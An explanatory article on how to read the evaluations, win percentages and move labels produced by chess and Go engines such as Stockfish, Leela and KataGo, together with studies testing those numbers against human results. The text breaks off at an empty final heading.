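# Turning the judgments of superhuman game engines into advice people can use

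## What a game engine reports to the person reviewing a game

A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations of a game and evaluates the positions they lead to. Go, the East Asian game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory, has similar engines. The best engines in both games are far stronger than any human, and several are free. Players review their own games by loading the moves into an engine, stepping through them one at a time and comparing each with the move the engine ranks highest.

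For each position, the engine prints a line of moves and an evaluation, which is a single number for how well one side stands, but it gives no reasons. A coach reviewing the same position might tell the student that the enemy king has no way out of the corner, a remark the student could use again in another game. Turning the engine's output into a remark like that, and making sure it is true, is a research problem of its own.

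Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for decades. For most of that time, they combined fast search with scoring rules that people wrote by hand. In 2017, as Wu recounts in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020), DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in Go only by playing against itself, and DeepMind's AlphaZero then did the same in chess and shogi. Two open-source engines follow that design, Leela Chess Zero and Wu's own Go engine, KataGo. Volunteers were still training KataGo in September 2026. Stockfish, the strongest engine of the older kind, has moved towards this design. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, replaced the last hand-written scoring rules with a neural network, and the developers of Stockfish 19 (2026) trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored.

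### A report on one chess position

A programming tutorial, *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021), runs Stockfish on a position from late in a game. White has a rook and six pawns against a rook and two pawns, so on a count of material White is well ahead. But it is Black's move, and White's king stands in the corner on h1, with the black king on f4 and the black rook on d2. (A letter names the column of a square and a number names the row.)

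Stockfish returns one line of text. Its evaluation is "mate 3", meaning Black can force checkmate in three moves. The line also gives the main line, the sequence of best moves it found for both sides. Black's king moves to g3, White's rook takes a pawn on e4, Black's rook gives check on d1, White's rook blocks on e1, and Black captures it with checkmate. That sequence is five plies long, where a ply is one move by one player. The rest of the text describes the search, which covered 143,187 positions in 40 milliseconds and reached depth 245.

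Most positions contain no forced mate, so the engine reports a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In the printout in lucidar.me's *How to use Stockfish in command line*, the first score for the starting position is 2 centipawns in White's favor, which is practically level, and the first choice is a knight move to f3.

By default, Stockfish prints only its first choice of move. The MultiPV setting can raise this to as many as 256 moves, according to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*. Stockfish's FAQ recommends leaving the setting at 1, because time spent on the other moves weakens the analysis of the best one. A reviewer who wants to compare moves has to accept a weaker analysis of the best move or let the engine run longer.

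### How search produces the number

Stockfish evaluates a position by assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can reply in ways that lead to positions worth +3.00 or −1.00 pawns to White. After the second, Black's replies lead to positions worth +0.50 or +0.80. Black would choose −1.00 after the first move and +0.50 after the second, so White should play the second move. The position is therefore evaluated at +0.50, and the +3.00 has no effect on the result. This procedure is called minimax, and the engine applies it repeatedly, searching one ply deeper each time. The neural network scores only the positions where the search stops.

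Depth is the number of these rounds, and people easily misread it. If the engine examined every move, depth 9 would mean that it had seen everything within nine plies, which is enough to find any mate in five. According to the FAQ, such a complete search is practical only to depth 8, maybe 10. To get further, Stockfish discards most moves early, examines doubtful ones only shallowly and follows important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per ply out of the 20 to 40 available. That gives about 640 million positions, whereas a full search with 30 moves at each turn would involve a 74-digit number of them. Searching so selectively makes Stockfish strong, but it also means that the engine sometimes misses a short mate until the depth is high. In the tutorial's example, the depth counter stood at 245, yet the longest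 line searched was six plies, because no longer line could improve on a mate in three.

A score of +1.00 once meant an advantage worth roughly one pawn. Stockfish's developers now scale the score so that +1.00 means a 50 percent chance of winning and 0.00 means a nearly certain draw. They based those chances on games Stockfish played against itself, at one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. Some programs and websites convert the score into a win percentage.

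### Move probabilities, position value and visit counts

AlphaZero and its successors search in another way. Their network takes a position and produces two outputs, which Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes. One is a probability for every legal move, a first guess at what is worth playing. The other is a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. (Leela's own network outputs separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the search uses the first minus the last.)

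The search then grows a tree of positions by repeated visits. On each visit the program walks down from the current position, choosing a move at every step, until it comes to a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every position along the path. At each step it follows the move with the highest sum Q + U, where

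U = c × P × √N_total / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited it, N_total is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The engine explores moves with a high P early. A move's bonus U shrinks as its visits increase, so further visits depend more and more on Q. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

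KataGo's documentation includes a complete example report. The position comes from the opening of a Go game in which Black began with two extra stones. It is White's turn, and the program has used 500 visits.

| White's move | Network's probability | Visits | Black's win rate | Black's score lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 89.3% | 495 | 86.7% | 8.2 points |
| D4 | 2.2% | 2 | 93.7% | 12.3 points |
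| Q16 | 0.7% | 1 | 93.9% | 13.0 points |
| D16 | 0.6% | 1 | 93.5% | 12.1 points |

The figures are given from Black's point of view, so lower is better for White. An option in KataGo's configuration file sets the point of view, and a reader who overlooks it can rank the moves backwards.

KataGo's search value blends win rate and score. For White it is −0.75 after Q5 and −0.93 after D4. With the constant of 1.1 that Wu gives in the paper, the bonus is 0.04 for Q5 and 0.18 for D4. The sums are −0.71 and −0.75, so the next visit would go to Q5 again. A reviewer can also use the visit counts to judge how reliable each number is. The figures for Q5 are based on 495 visits, while those for Q16 and D16 are based on one network evaluation each. D16 is the fourth choice even though its win rate is slightly better for White than those of the second and third, because such a difference means nothing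 on one visit.

### What a Go engine adds

At the end of a game of Go, players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player receives compensation, typically 7.5 points. A Go engine can therefore predict the margin of victory as well as the winner. The win rate is a side's estimated chance of winning, and the score lead is the number of points by which the engine expects that side to win. KataGo's documentation defines the score lead as the number of points the leader would have to give up for the game to be even. On request, KataGo also reports expected ownership, a number between −1 and 1 for each intersection that indicates whose territory it will probably be. Values near zero mark areas still in dispute.

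Wu added score and ownership predictions to make training more efficient. A win or loss alone does not show the network which part of the board decided the game, whereas ownership shows where its prediction was wrong. The same outputs show a person reviewing a game the predicted score and roughly which areas each player will own. Chess engines have no standard equivalent.

The score lead also helps when the win rate is unstable. Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, argue that engines that report only a win rate are unreliable for analysing human games, because the win rate swings wildly when the two sides are close. Near the end of a tight game, a one-point slip can turn a probable win into a probable loss, while the score lead changes by only one point. Gao and colleagues ran KataGo over 98,525 professional games with 100 visits per move. They repeated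 the analysis with 1,000 visits wherever the win rate jumped by more than 10 percent or the score by more than 5 points, since a reviewer would want to call a move a mistake at those moments and a quick reading might not be reliable.

### Ratings, and how far engines exceed people

A rating is a measure of playing strength used to predict results. In the Elo system, which chess uses, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected score is 0.76 with a 200-point lead and 0.91 with a 400-point lead.

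The highest human rating in December 2026 was Magnus Carlsen's 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Engine ratings run to about 4000, but the difference between the two isn't meaningful, because engines earn their ratings against other engines. Engine lists also disagree with each other. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess with shuffled starting positions, while Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rates it at 3612. Stefan Pohl, who runs his own list, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo. To put Stockfish on the human scale, a human would have to take at least a handful of draws and wins from it, which the FAQ describes as almost impossible.

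Handicap games give a better idea of how far engines are ahead of people. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a version of Leela that starts without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, by 14 to 2 in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook, had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. People do much better with more time. In the Jerusalem event, where each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, Leela performed at a rating of 2321 without a rook. The project estimates that in slow games Leela without a knight would be an even match for a grandmaster rated about 2600, but this estimate is based on very few slow games at that handicap.

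*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a blitz contest in March 2026 in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games would win 300 dollars. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, succeeded, winning 20 to 14.

### What the report lacks, and what a reviewer wants from it

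Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran that contest, says the bot starts from a position bad enough to resign. That would be true against another engine, but grandmasters still lost to the bot from the winning side. An evaluation describes what follows if both players continue at engine level, so it doesn't forecast the result between two club players with ten minutes left. Stockfish's developers fitted its evaluation scale to games it played against itself. KataGo by default treats both players as equally strong searchers, though it has an optional setting for when they are not.

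A separate defect is that the engine gives no reason for its judgment. Stockfish does not even label moves; according to its FAQ, websites add labels such as "blunder" and "brilliant" based on its output. A reader can't always work out the reason from the main line either. In the chess ending above, the line runs to checkmate, so a patient beginner can find the reason by playing it out. KataGo's main line after Q5 is eleven moves long and stops with Black about 8 points ahead. Nothing in those moves shows why White would be 4 points worse off after D4. The judgment rests on the network's outputs for the positions along the way, which are also numbers.

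Reviewers want different things from the report, and it comes closest to supplying a verdict on the move they played. A reviewer can subtract the evaluation of that move from the evaluation of the engine's first choice. By this measure, White's D4 loses about 4 points, or 7 percentage points of win rate. The search visited D4 only twice, so a careful reviewer would run the analysis again from the position after the move.

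Some players review a game to find a better move for next time. The engine's first choice may be best only for someone who finds the five precise moves that have to follow, and a player who misses one of them can end up worse off than after a simpler alternative. Recommending a move that a given player can handle requires predicting what that player will do next. Human models, which are networks trained on human games, are designed to make these predictions.

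The third aim is to learn an idea that can be reused. In the chess ending, Black's king move, which captures nothing and gives no check, takes away g2 and h2. White's king could have escaped to those two squares, and without them the rook's check along the bottom row is mate. A player who understands this can look for it in any ending where a king is in the corner, wherever the pawns are. Stockfish's output contains the five plies that carry out the idea, but the person reading them has to work out the idea. In the Go position, where the line doesn't end in anything as clear as checkmate, even a strong player may be unable to do so.

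## Reading centipawn scores and win percentages correctly

To convert an evaluation into a chance of winning, someone has to collect positions that an engine has scored, look up how the games ended and fit a curve to the results. The percentage therefore depends on who played those games. Lichess, a free chess website, uses games between strong human players, while Stockfish's developers use games that Stockfish plays against itself. A score of +1.00 converts to 59 percent on Lichess and to 75 percent of the points in Stockfish's model. A user in the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* asked which of the two curves was still valid. Both are valid, the Lichess curve for games between strong humans and the engine's for games Stockfish plays against itself.

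### The Lichess formula

Lichess takes Stockfish's evaluation c, in centipawns, and computes

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)).

For a score of +1.00, c is 100 and e^(−0.368) is 0.692, so the result is 100 / 1.692, or 59.1. A level position gives 50. These numbers are expected scores, although Lichess describes them as the chance of winning. Two equal players who sometimes draw each win less than half their games, so 50 can't be their chance of winning.

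The constant comes from human games. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) explains that Lichess previously used a curve drawn up by hand. To fit the new curve, its developer took all 87 million games from June 2022 and kept those in which both players were rated at least 2300 and the time limit was at least eight minutes, excluding games that ended by timeout, by abandonment or after a few moves. That left 75,000 data points. Lichess applies the resulting curve to all players, including beginners.

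The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same centipawn loss lowers the win percentage more in an even position than in a lopsided one. A player who drops from 0.00 to −3.00 goes from 50 percent to 25. A player who drops from +10.00 to +7.00 also loses 300 centipawns but only goes from 97.5 percent to 92.9, because a position at +7.00 is still easy to win. Lichess gives this as its main reason for not judging moves in centipawns.

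### Stockfish's win, draw and loss model

Stockfish's developers set +1.00 at a 50 percent chance of winning, but that leaves open what happens in the other half of the games. They answer this with a separate model of wins, draws and losses, and they refit it from time to time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces the developers' notes on the fit of September 2026, which drew on 109 million positions from about two million games. If s is the printed score in pawns, the model for a typical middlegame amount of material is

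chance of a win = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − s) / 0.199))

chance of a loss = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + s) / 0.199)),

and the remaining games are draws. At +1.00 the first exponent is zero, which gives the 50 percent. The chance of a loss is below 1 in 20,000, so practically all the other games are draws, and the expected score is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75. At 0.00, the model predicts a draw 98.7 percent of the time.

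A one-point rise in the score can turn a likely draw into a likely win. The stronger side wins only 7.5 percent of games at +0.50 but 92.5 percent at +1.50. A score of +1.50 is therefore nearly decisive between two copies of Stockfish, though people used to the older scale, on which +1.00 meant an extra pawn, may read it as a moderate edge. Turning on the UCI_ShowWDL option gives the chances of a win, draw and loss directly, and some chess programs display them.

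Refitting also changes the printed scores. An earlier notice from Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026), records that the constant that divides Stockfish's internal value rose from 377 to 385 in January 2026. In September the developers cut it to 304. A position that an August build scored at +0.78 now scores about +1.00, although the engine plays as before. Anyone who compares an old printout with a new one could mistake the change of scale for a change in the engine's assessment.

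Lichess's constant doesn't follow these adjustments automatically. The data behind it are from June 2022, six months before Stockfish 15.1 introduced the 50 percent convention and shrank the scores slightly. If Lichess adopts the September scale but keeps its formula, a position that used to read +2.00 will read about +2.56, and its win percentage will rise from 68 to 72 without any change in how people play it. That error is modest, but it is nearly as large as the smallest drop in win percentage for which Lichess criticizes a move.

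Some printed scores don't belong on either curve. When Stockfish finds a forced way into an ending that a tablebase (a database of solved endings) lists as won, it reports a score close to 200 pawns, which doesn't measure material. According to Stockfish's FAQ, each hundredth below 200.00 stands for one ply, so 199.50 means the solved ending is 50 plies away.

### Why the conversion depends on rating

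Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, works through the conversion problem in the University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025). He took more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated within 10 points of 2000, sorted them by evaluation, divided them into blocks of 100 and plotted each block's average result. The points lie almost exactly on a curve that is S-shaped like Lichess's but levels off at about 0.025 and 0.975 instead of 0 and 1, so a player in a hopeless position still scores about one win in 40 games, or one draw in 20. Regan warns that positions from the same game share a result, and that treating them as independent makes the fit look more certain than it is.

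The slope of the curve that converts evaluations into win percentages depends on how strong the players are. Two strong players make fewer large errors after one of them gets ahead, so the advantage more often lasts until the end of the game. In the Elo system, by contrast, a given lead in rating points predicts the same expected result for beginners as for masters. Regan asks "whose win expectation will you use?" because anyone converting an evaluation has to choose a rating level first.

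AlphaZero-type engines avoid the choice only because they estimate results at their own level of play. The Lichess blog post *How Lost is a Losing Position?* compares Leela's conversion with games from an online league that gives each player 45 minutes plus 45 seconds a move. The players' results differed by 15 to 20 percent from what Leela's curve predicted for the same scores.

The post also reports how the slope changes with rating, based on samples of 1,000 three-minute games at each level. The curves for weak and strong players nearly coincide around 0.00 and are still close at −1.00. At −3.00, weak players save noticeably more points than strong players do, because their opponents more often fail to convert the advantage into a win. One-minute games had the flattest curve, but extra time hardly changed the curve once players had a few minutes each.

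At the top of the rating range, jk_182 ran Stockfish on about 4,500 recent tournament games for *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, then fitted Lichess's type of curve to the games in which one player was rated above 2500 and the two were less than 50 points apart. The best constant was 0.007545, about twice Lichess's. With this constant, +1.00 corresponds to an expected score of 68 percent. From about +3.00 upwards, the curve predicts more points than the grandmasters scored, and jk_182 preferred another function there.

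| Printed score | Stockfish against itself | Grandmasters, slow games | Lichess formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 96% | 76% | 63% |
| +2.00 | 99.7% | 82% | 68% |

All the figures are expected scores. At +0.50, both groups of humans score slightly better than Stockfish, because Stockfish almost always holds the draw from the worse side and people often don't. At +2.00, Stockfish virtually always wins, while the Lichess players still lose a third of the points. Skill explains only part of the gap between the two human columns, because the grandmasters had more time and the older Lichess data predate Stockfish's change of scale.

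Even the Lichess column is probably too steep for a player rated 1200. If the website reports that a move lowered a player's win percentage by 15 points, that figure applies to games between players rated 2300, and the same move probably changed the expected result by less in a game between two players rated 1200.

### How websites turn a drop into a label

Lichess judges a move by how much it lowers the player's win percentage. A drop of at least 5 percentage points counts as an inaccuracy, 10 as a mistake and 15 as a blunder. The source code lists these cutoffs as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The developer who fitted the win percentage curve used a scale from −1 to +1, on which 0.3 covers 15 percentage points, and labels from real games fit this reading. A contributor to the forum thread *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?* misreads the cutoffs as 10, 20 and 30 percentage points.

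One of those games appears in another Lichess thread, *Relative Accuracy in Chess Insights*. On move 16, Black put a rook on g6, and White's score rose from +0.81 to +2.84. The formula converts these scores to win percentages of 57.4 and 74.0 for White, so Black lost 16.6 points, and Lichess called the move a blunder. In another game from the thread, a player who was already winning easily made a move that reduced the advantage by 1.20 pawns. That lowered the player's win percentage by only 5.7 points, and Lichess called it an inaccuracy. From a level position, losing the same 1.20 pawns would have lowered it by 11 points and counted as a mistake.

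Lichess also gives each move an accuracy between 0 and 100. With d as the drop in win percentage, the formula is

accuracy = 103.1668 × e^(−0.04354 × d) − 3.1669.

The rook move gets 103.1668 × 0.485 − 3.17, or 47. A move that loses nothing gets 100. To score the whole game, Lichess divides it into short overlapping stretches and measures how much the win percentage varies in each. It then calculates a mean of the move accuracies that gives more weight to the stretches with more variation, and a harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply. The game's accuracy is the midpoint of the two. Without the weighting, a game with nine perfect moves and one move with an accuracy of 25 has an ordinary mean of 92.5 and a harmonic mean of 76.9, so it gets about 85.

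Lichess tuned this method to match what players felt a game's accuracy should be, so a score of 85 has no meaning outside it. The score also depends on the kind of game. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, a post on the Chess Engine Lab blog, examines Blübaum against Sindarov from the 2026 Candidates tournament, a game with a long, level ending. Lichess's method gives the players 95.5 and 94.3 for the whole game, but 92.8 and 90.6 for the first 32 moves. Long, safe endings raise a player's score, as does an opponent's early collapse, which leaves easy moves to find. Lichess therefore advises players not to treat an opponent's 96 percent as evidence of cheating.

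The labels also miss some large errors. A player with less than a 15 percent chance of winning can't lose 15 points, so below about −4.7 even giving away the queen doesn't count as a blunder under the ordinary rule. Lichess handles forced mates separately, and allowing one can still be a blunder in a position that bad. The rule doesn't distinguish between ruining a position and failing to punish the opponent's error, either. If both players keep overlooking the same difficult tactic, each can collect a series of blunders without ever putting a piece in danger.

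Chess.com, the largest chess website, uses similar cutoffs, but its conversion takes the player's rating into account. According to a copy of the site's help text in joseph1000000's forum thread *Playing with computer*, a loss of 0.05 to 0.10 expected points is an inaccuracy, 0.10 to 0.20 is a mistake, and more than 0.20 is a blunder. The text doesn't give the conversion formula, but the two human curves above show how much it could matter. Black's rook move loses 0.17 expected points with Lichess's constant, which makes it a mistake, but 0.25 with the grandmaster constant, which makes it a blunder.

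Chess.com has since narrowed the blunder label. In *New Classification System in Game Review*, drittman13 announced that a blunder must now do concrete damage, such as losing material, as well as cause a large fall in the evaluation, because some falls reflect positional problems that the opponent could exploit only with long, precise play. "Brilliant" depends even less on the evaluation. According to the help text, it marks a good piece sacrifice, and the site is more generous to newer players about what counts as one. These changes probably bring the labels closer to how a coach would use them, but they also make it impossible to infer the size of the fall from the label.

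### Win rate and score lead in Go

Go engines report a win rate directly, and it too applies to games played at the engine's level. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) compares KataGo's estimates with the results of 98,043 professional games, grouped by komi, the points White receives for moving second. With a komi of 7.5, KataGo gave Black a 39 percent chance, but Black won 46.9 percent of 26,819 games. With a komi of 4.5, it gave Black a 64 percent chance, but Black won 55.5 percent of 1,123 games. Both results were closer to even than KataGo's estimates.

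The bigger problem for a reviewer is that the change in win rate after a move depends on the stage of the game as well as the quality of the move. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) gives the example of a move that loses one point, which may lower the win rate by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end.

A simple model reproduces both figures. In it, the final margin follows a bell curve centered on the current score lead, and the win rate is the share of the curve above zero. Early in the game, much is undecided, so the curve is wide. If its standard deviation is 8 points, a player who slips from half a point ahead to half a point behind goes from a 52.5 percent chance of winning to 47.5. The same slip near the end, when little can change and the standard deviation might be 0.75 points, takes the player from 75 percent to 25. KataGo reports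 an uncertainty for the score that corresponds to the width of this curve. Gao and colleagues note that the search makes it too large, but they still find it a good indicator of how unsettled a position is.

The win rate can also hide errors. If a player leads by 20 points and the standard deviation is 5, the win rate is above 99.9 percent, and giving up 5 points lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first superhuman Go program, became famous for such "slack" moves, which people took for mistakes until they realized that the program treated large and small wins as equal. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen found the same pattern in an online game in which they suspected White of using an engine. White played almost perfectly until the win rate reached 98 percent at move 86, then began to lose points while the win rate stayed the same. A student who copies an engine's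 moves from an already decided game may be copying moves that give points away.

Handicap games show how both effects combine. The stronger player takes White, and Black begins with several extra stones. Black may lose a little of the lead on every move while Black's win rate stays above 90 percent. When the lead disappears, the win rate collapses. A reviewer who sees only the win-rate graph will look for something special in the last small error, though it was no worse than the earlier ones.

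The score can also mislead when the engine reports it as an average margin. A player with an 80 percent chance of losing by 2 points and a 20 percent chance of capturing a large group and winning by 30 is ahead by 4.4 points on average, but will probably lose. KataGo's score lead avoids this contradiction in principle because it is defined as the number of points that would make the game even. A reviewer still does better to read both numbers, because the score lead measures how many points a move gave away and the win rate shows whether those points mattered for the result.

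### How to read a number

A reviewer can check an evaluation in four steps before drawing a conclusion from it.

1. Find out which engine produced it, and which version. Two tools on the same website may differ. PedroPinhata, in *Game Review Now More Human*, announced that Chess.com's Game Review had replaced Stockfish with Torch Human, which picks the most human-looking of the strongest moves, while the site's self-analysis board stayed as it was. With Stockfish, scores from before and after September 2026 are on different scales.

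2. Identify the scale and the side it refers to. A percentage may be a chance of winning outright or an expected score, and it may come from engine games or human ones. If it comes from human games, compare their ratings with your own. Ratings from different websites or federations aren't interchangeable, so a 2300 on Lichess isn't the same as a 2300 in tournament chess.

3. Check how long the engine searched, and search again if the conclusion matters. Playing a move on the board effectively makes the search deeper, so the score can change even after the best move. In one game from the Lichess forum, the website's quick analysis gave +8.6 in a position where a search to depth 47 had found a forced mate, so even Black's best reply would have counted as a mistake. For Go, look at the visits. The 100 per move that Gao and colleagues used suit a large collection of games, but Egri-Nagy and Törmänen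 chose 100,000 for detailed work on single positions.

4. Decide whether the difference is large enough to care about. In chess, convert both scores to win percentages before subtracting. Lichess ignores drops below 5 points, which is a sensible minimum for a game between club players. If the score of a single move wanders by 4 points as the search gets deeper, a 4-point gap between two moves is no reason to prefer either. In Go, start with the loss in points, and set aside the moves played after the game was decided. Gao does this when calculating a professional's average loss, leaving out every move after the leader's win rate has settled above 90 percent or the lead above 3 points.

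## Checking whether the number holds for human players

Every conversion curve gives 50 percent for a score of 0.00, so a level score is the easiest one to test on people. If that figure holds for people, two equally rated players who repeatedly reach such a position should each take about half the points, though not necessarily by drawing. Two copies of Stockfish draw almost every game from 0.00, while the Lichess players in the largest test so far drew 4 to 6 percent of theirs.

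### Human results from level openings

Park (2026) ran that test in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, using Lichess games from October 2025. Park took opening positions that players had reached at least 1,000 times in the first half of the month and analyzed them with Stockfish 18. A position qualified if its score at depth 28 was within 10 centipawns of zero and its scores at depths 20, 25 and 28 differed by no more than 50 centipawns. This left 1,661 positions, which players reached 16.1 million times in about nine million games.

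The players on one side of a position may be stronger, so the raw results alone would not settle the question. Park therefore fitted a model that predicts White's score from the two ratings and the time limit, and subtracted the prediction from White's score. The position's skew is the average difference. If the model predicts 0.52 for White and White scores 0.56 on average, the skew is 4 percentage points in White's favor.

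Any set of games will show some skew by chance. To find out how much of the skew was real, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only the games between players in the same group. Park then measured every skew separately in each group, so the two measurements had no players in common. Park also subtracted the average skew of each opening family, so that a position could not stand out merely because its whole opening suits one side.

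The skews in one group predicted those in the other with a slope of 0.69. A position that stood 3 points above its family's average in the first group stood about 2 points above it in the second. Chance alone would give a slope near zero, and when Park shuffled the positions within their families 1,000 times, no shuffle came close to 0.69. The slope is below 1 mainly because each skew is a noisy estimate. For the 150 most common positions, which have the least noise, the slope rises to 0.94. The October skews also predicted those of June 2026 with a slope of 0.90, and the pattern was just as clear in June games between players who did not appear in the October data.

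The median skew, however, is only 0.018, or about 2 percentage points, which is what a rating lead of about 18 points would produce. Noise inflates the measured skews, so the true median is probably slightly lower. For most common openings, then, 0.00 is a good forecast of how equal players will score.

The exceptions are few but large enough to matter. In 71 of the 1,661 positions, the skew was at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups, and in four it was at least 10. Some of these are sharp lines such as the Englund Gambit, in which Black offers a pawn on the first move, but Park also shows skews of 8 to 11 points in two calm positional openings, a Giuoco Pianissimo and an Advance Caro-Kann. A reviewer therefore can't find the exceptions just by looking for tactics. Small differences in the engine's score explain only about 2 percent of the variation within opening families,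 so they don't account for the exceptions either.

Thinking times show the same imbalance. In the 71 positions, players on the side that does worse took an average of 4.2 seconds over their next move, while players on the side that does better took 2.5. In comparable positions with little skew, players took 3.2 seconds. Park adjusted these times for the time limit and the move number. A second or two is too little to decide a game, so the extra thinking time is more likely a sign of the position's difficulty than the cause of the bad results.

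Park can't rule out that the skew comes from who chooses the position. Suppose the players who enter a certain line with Black have mostly studied it at home, while their opponents meet it unprepared. Black will then score better than the ratings predict, in both groups of accounts and in both months, even if the position is no easier for Black. The clock data also fit this explanation, because the favored side moves faster than players do in neutral positions, and people move faster when they reply from memory. Park plans a study that assigns players to the two sides at random, which would separate the causes. Until then, a player who takes up a line because it scores well may not get the same results without the same preparation. Also, three quarters of the data come from blitz, and there were too few slow games to tell whether the skews persist in them.

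In slow games between strong players, small engine advantages in the opening matter little. In *Is the First Engine Advantage a Good Predictor of the Outcome of a Game?*, two Lichess bloggers, experience and spirit, examined 76,540 games between titled players with nearly equal ratings above 2400. When White gained the first advantage, White won about 25 percent of the games if the advantage was 0.1 to 0.2 pawns and about 28 percent if it was 0.4 to 0.5.

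The bloggers also show a position that Stockfish evaluated at +0.1. White won 30 percent of the master games that reached it, and Black won 10 percent. Counting draws as half, White scored 60 percent, compared with about 54 percent in master games generally. The position looks like one of Park's exceptions, but the bloggers did not adjust this example for the players' ratings.

### Measuring difficulty from the gap between moves

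If one side does worse in a level position, its moves may be harder to find. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to measure this from the engine's output alone. The calculation starts from the gap Δ, the difference in centipawns between the best move and the second best. A player's skill enters as a second number, Δ₀, the smallest gap the player can reliably notice. The probability of finding the best move is then

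p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

With a gap much larger than Δ₀, p is close to 1. With no gap at all, p is one half, as if the player tossed a coin between the two moves. To follow the engine's main line for n plies, a player has to find the best move at every ply, the opponent's moves included, so the probabilities multiply. Barthelemy expresses the product as an entropy in bits:

S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

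Each additional bit halves the chance of finding the whole line. The maximum for eight plies is 8 bits, and a line of forced moves has an entropy of 0.

Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. Suppose the main line runs for eight plies, with a gap of 20 centipawns at each. For a beginner, p is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 0.55. That is 0.863 bits per ply and 6.9 bits for the line.

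| Player | Chance of finding each move | Entropy over eight plies | Chance of finding all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 55% | 6.9 bits | 0.8% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 5.9 bits | 1.7% |
| Expert | 88% | 1.5 bits | 36% |

Barthelemy applied the formula to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, treating 4 bits over eight plies as a manageable load for people. By this standard, the main line was usually too hard for beginners, whatever the score. For experts, it was too hard mostly when the score was within a pawn of zero. Nearly two thirds of the positions had scores in that range. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have little practical value for anyone below expert level.

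That conclusion depends heavily on the values of Δ₀, which are assumptions. Barthelemy took their order of magnitude from Chacoma's *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024), which found that players at every level choose more accurately when the gap is large. This supports the direction of the formula, but it doesn't establish that a beginner finds a move with a 20-centipawn gap 55 percent of the time. Barthelemy's study also included no moves played by beginners. Its beginner's curve comes from applying the formula to positions in elite games with a different value of Δ₀. And because Δ₀ is in centipawns, its meaning changes whenever Stockfish's developers rescale the score. After the September 2026 adjustment, a gap of 20 centipawns appears as about 25, which would lower the expert's entropy in the example from 1.5 bits to 0.9.

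A deeper problem is that the formula doesn't account for how hard a strong move is to see. If a quiet sacrifice gains an advantage worth three pawns and every other move leaves the position level, the gap is 300 centipawns. The formula then gives a beginner a 95 percent chance of playing the sacrifice, but a beginner may never consider it. A large gap makes the better move easy to choose once the player understands what both moves lead to, which is hard when the sacrifice is hidden.

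The formula errs in the opposite direction when two moves are equally good, overstating the difficulty. The gap between them is zero, so the formula adds a full bit, the maximum, even though the player loses nothing by picking either move. The entropy therefore measures how hard it is to reproduce the engine's main line, which may be much harder than maintaining the evaluation. This probably explains part of the peak for experts near 0.00, since level positions often offer several good moves.

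Barthelemy's later paper *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a study of chess with shuffled starting positions, compared the gap with the time people spend thinking. In about 3,300 moves from Lichess blitz games, players rated at least 2000 moved faster when the gap was wide. The trend broke down at very small gaps, probably because many of those were opening positions that the players knew by heart. So the gap captures some of what makes people hesitate, but people who hesitate don't necessarily make mistakes.

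The same paper applies the measure to each side separately, over the first ten moves from all 960 starting positions. The engine's score barely correlated with which side had the harder choices (r = 0.15). A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that the two players face equally difficult choices, at least as this formula measures difficulty.

### Natural-looking moves and solved endgames

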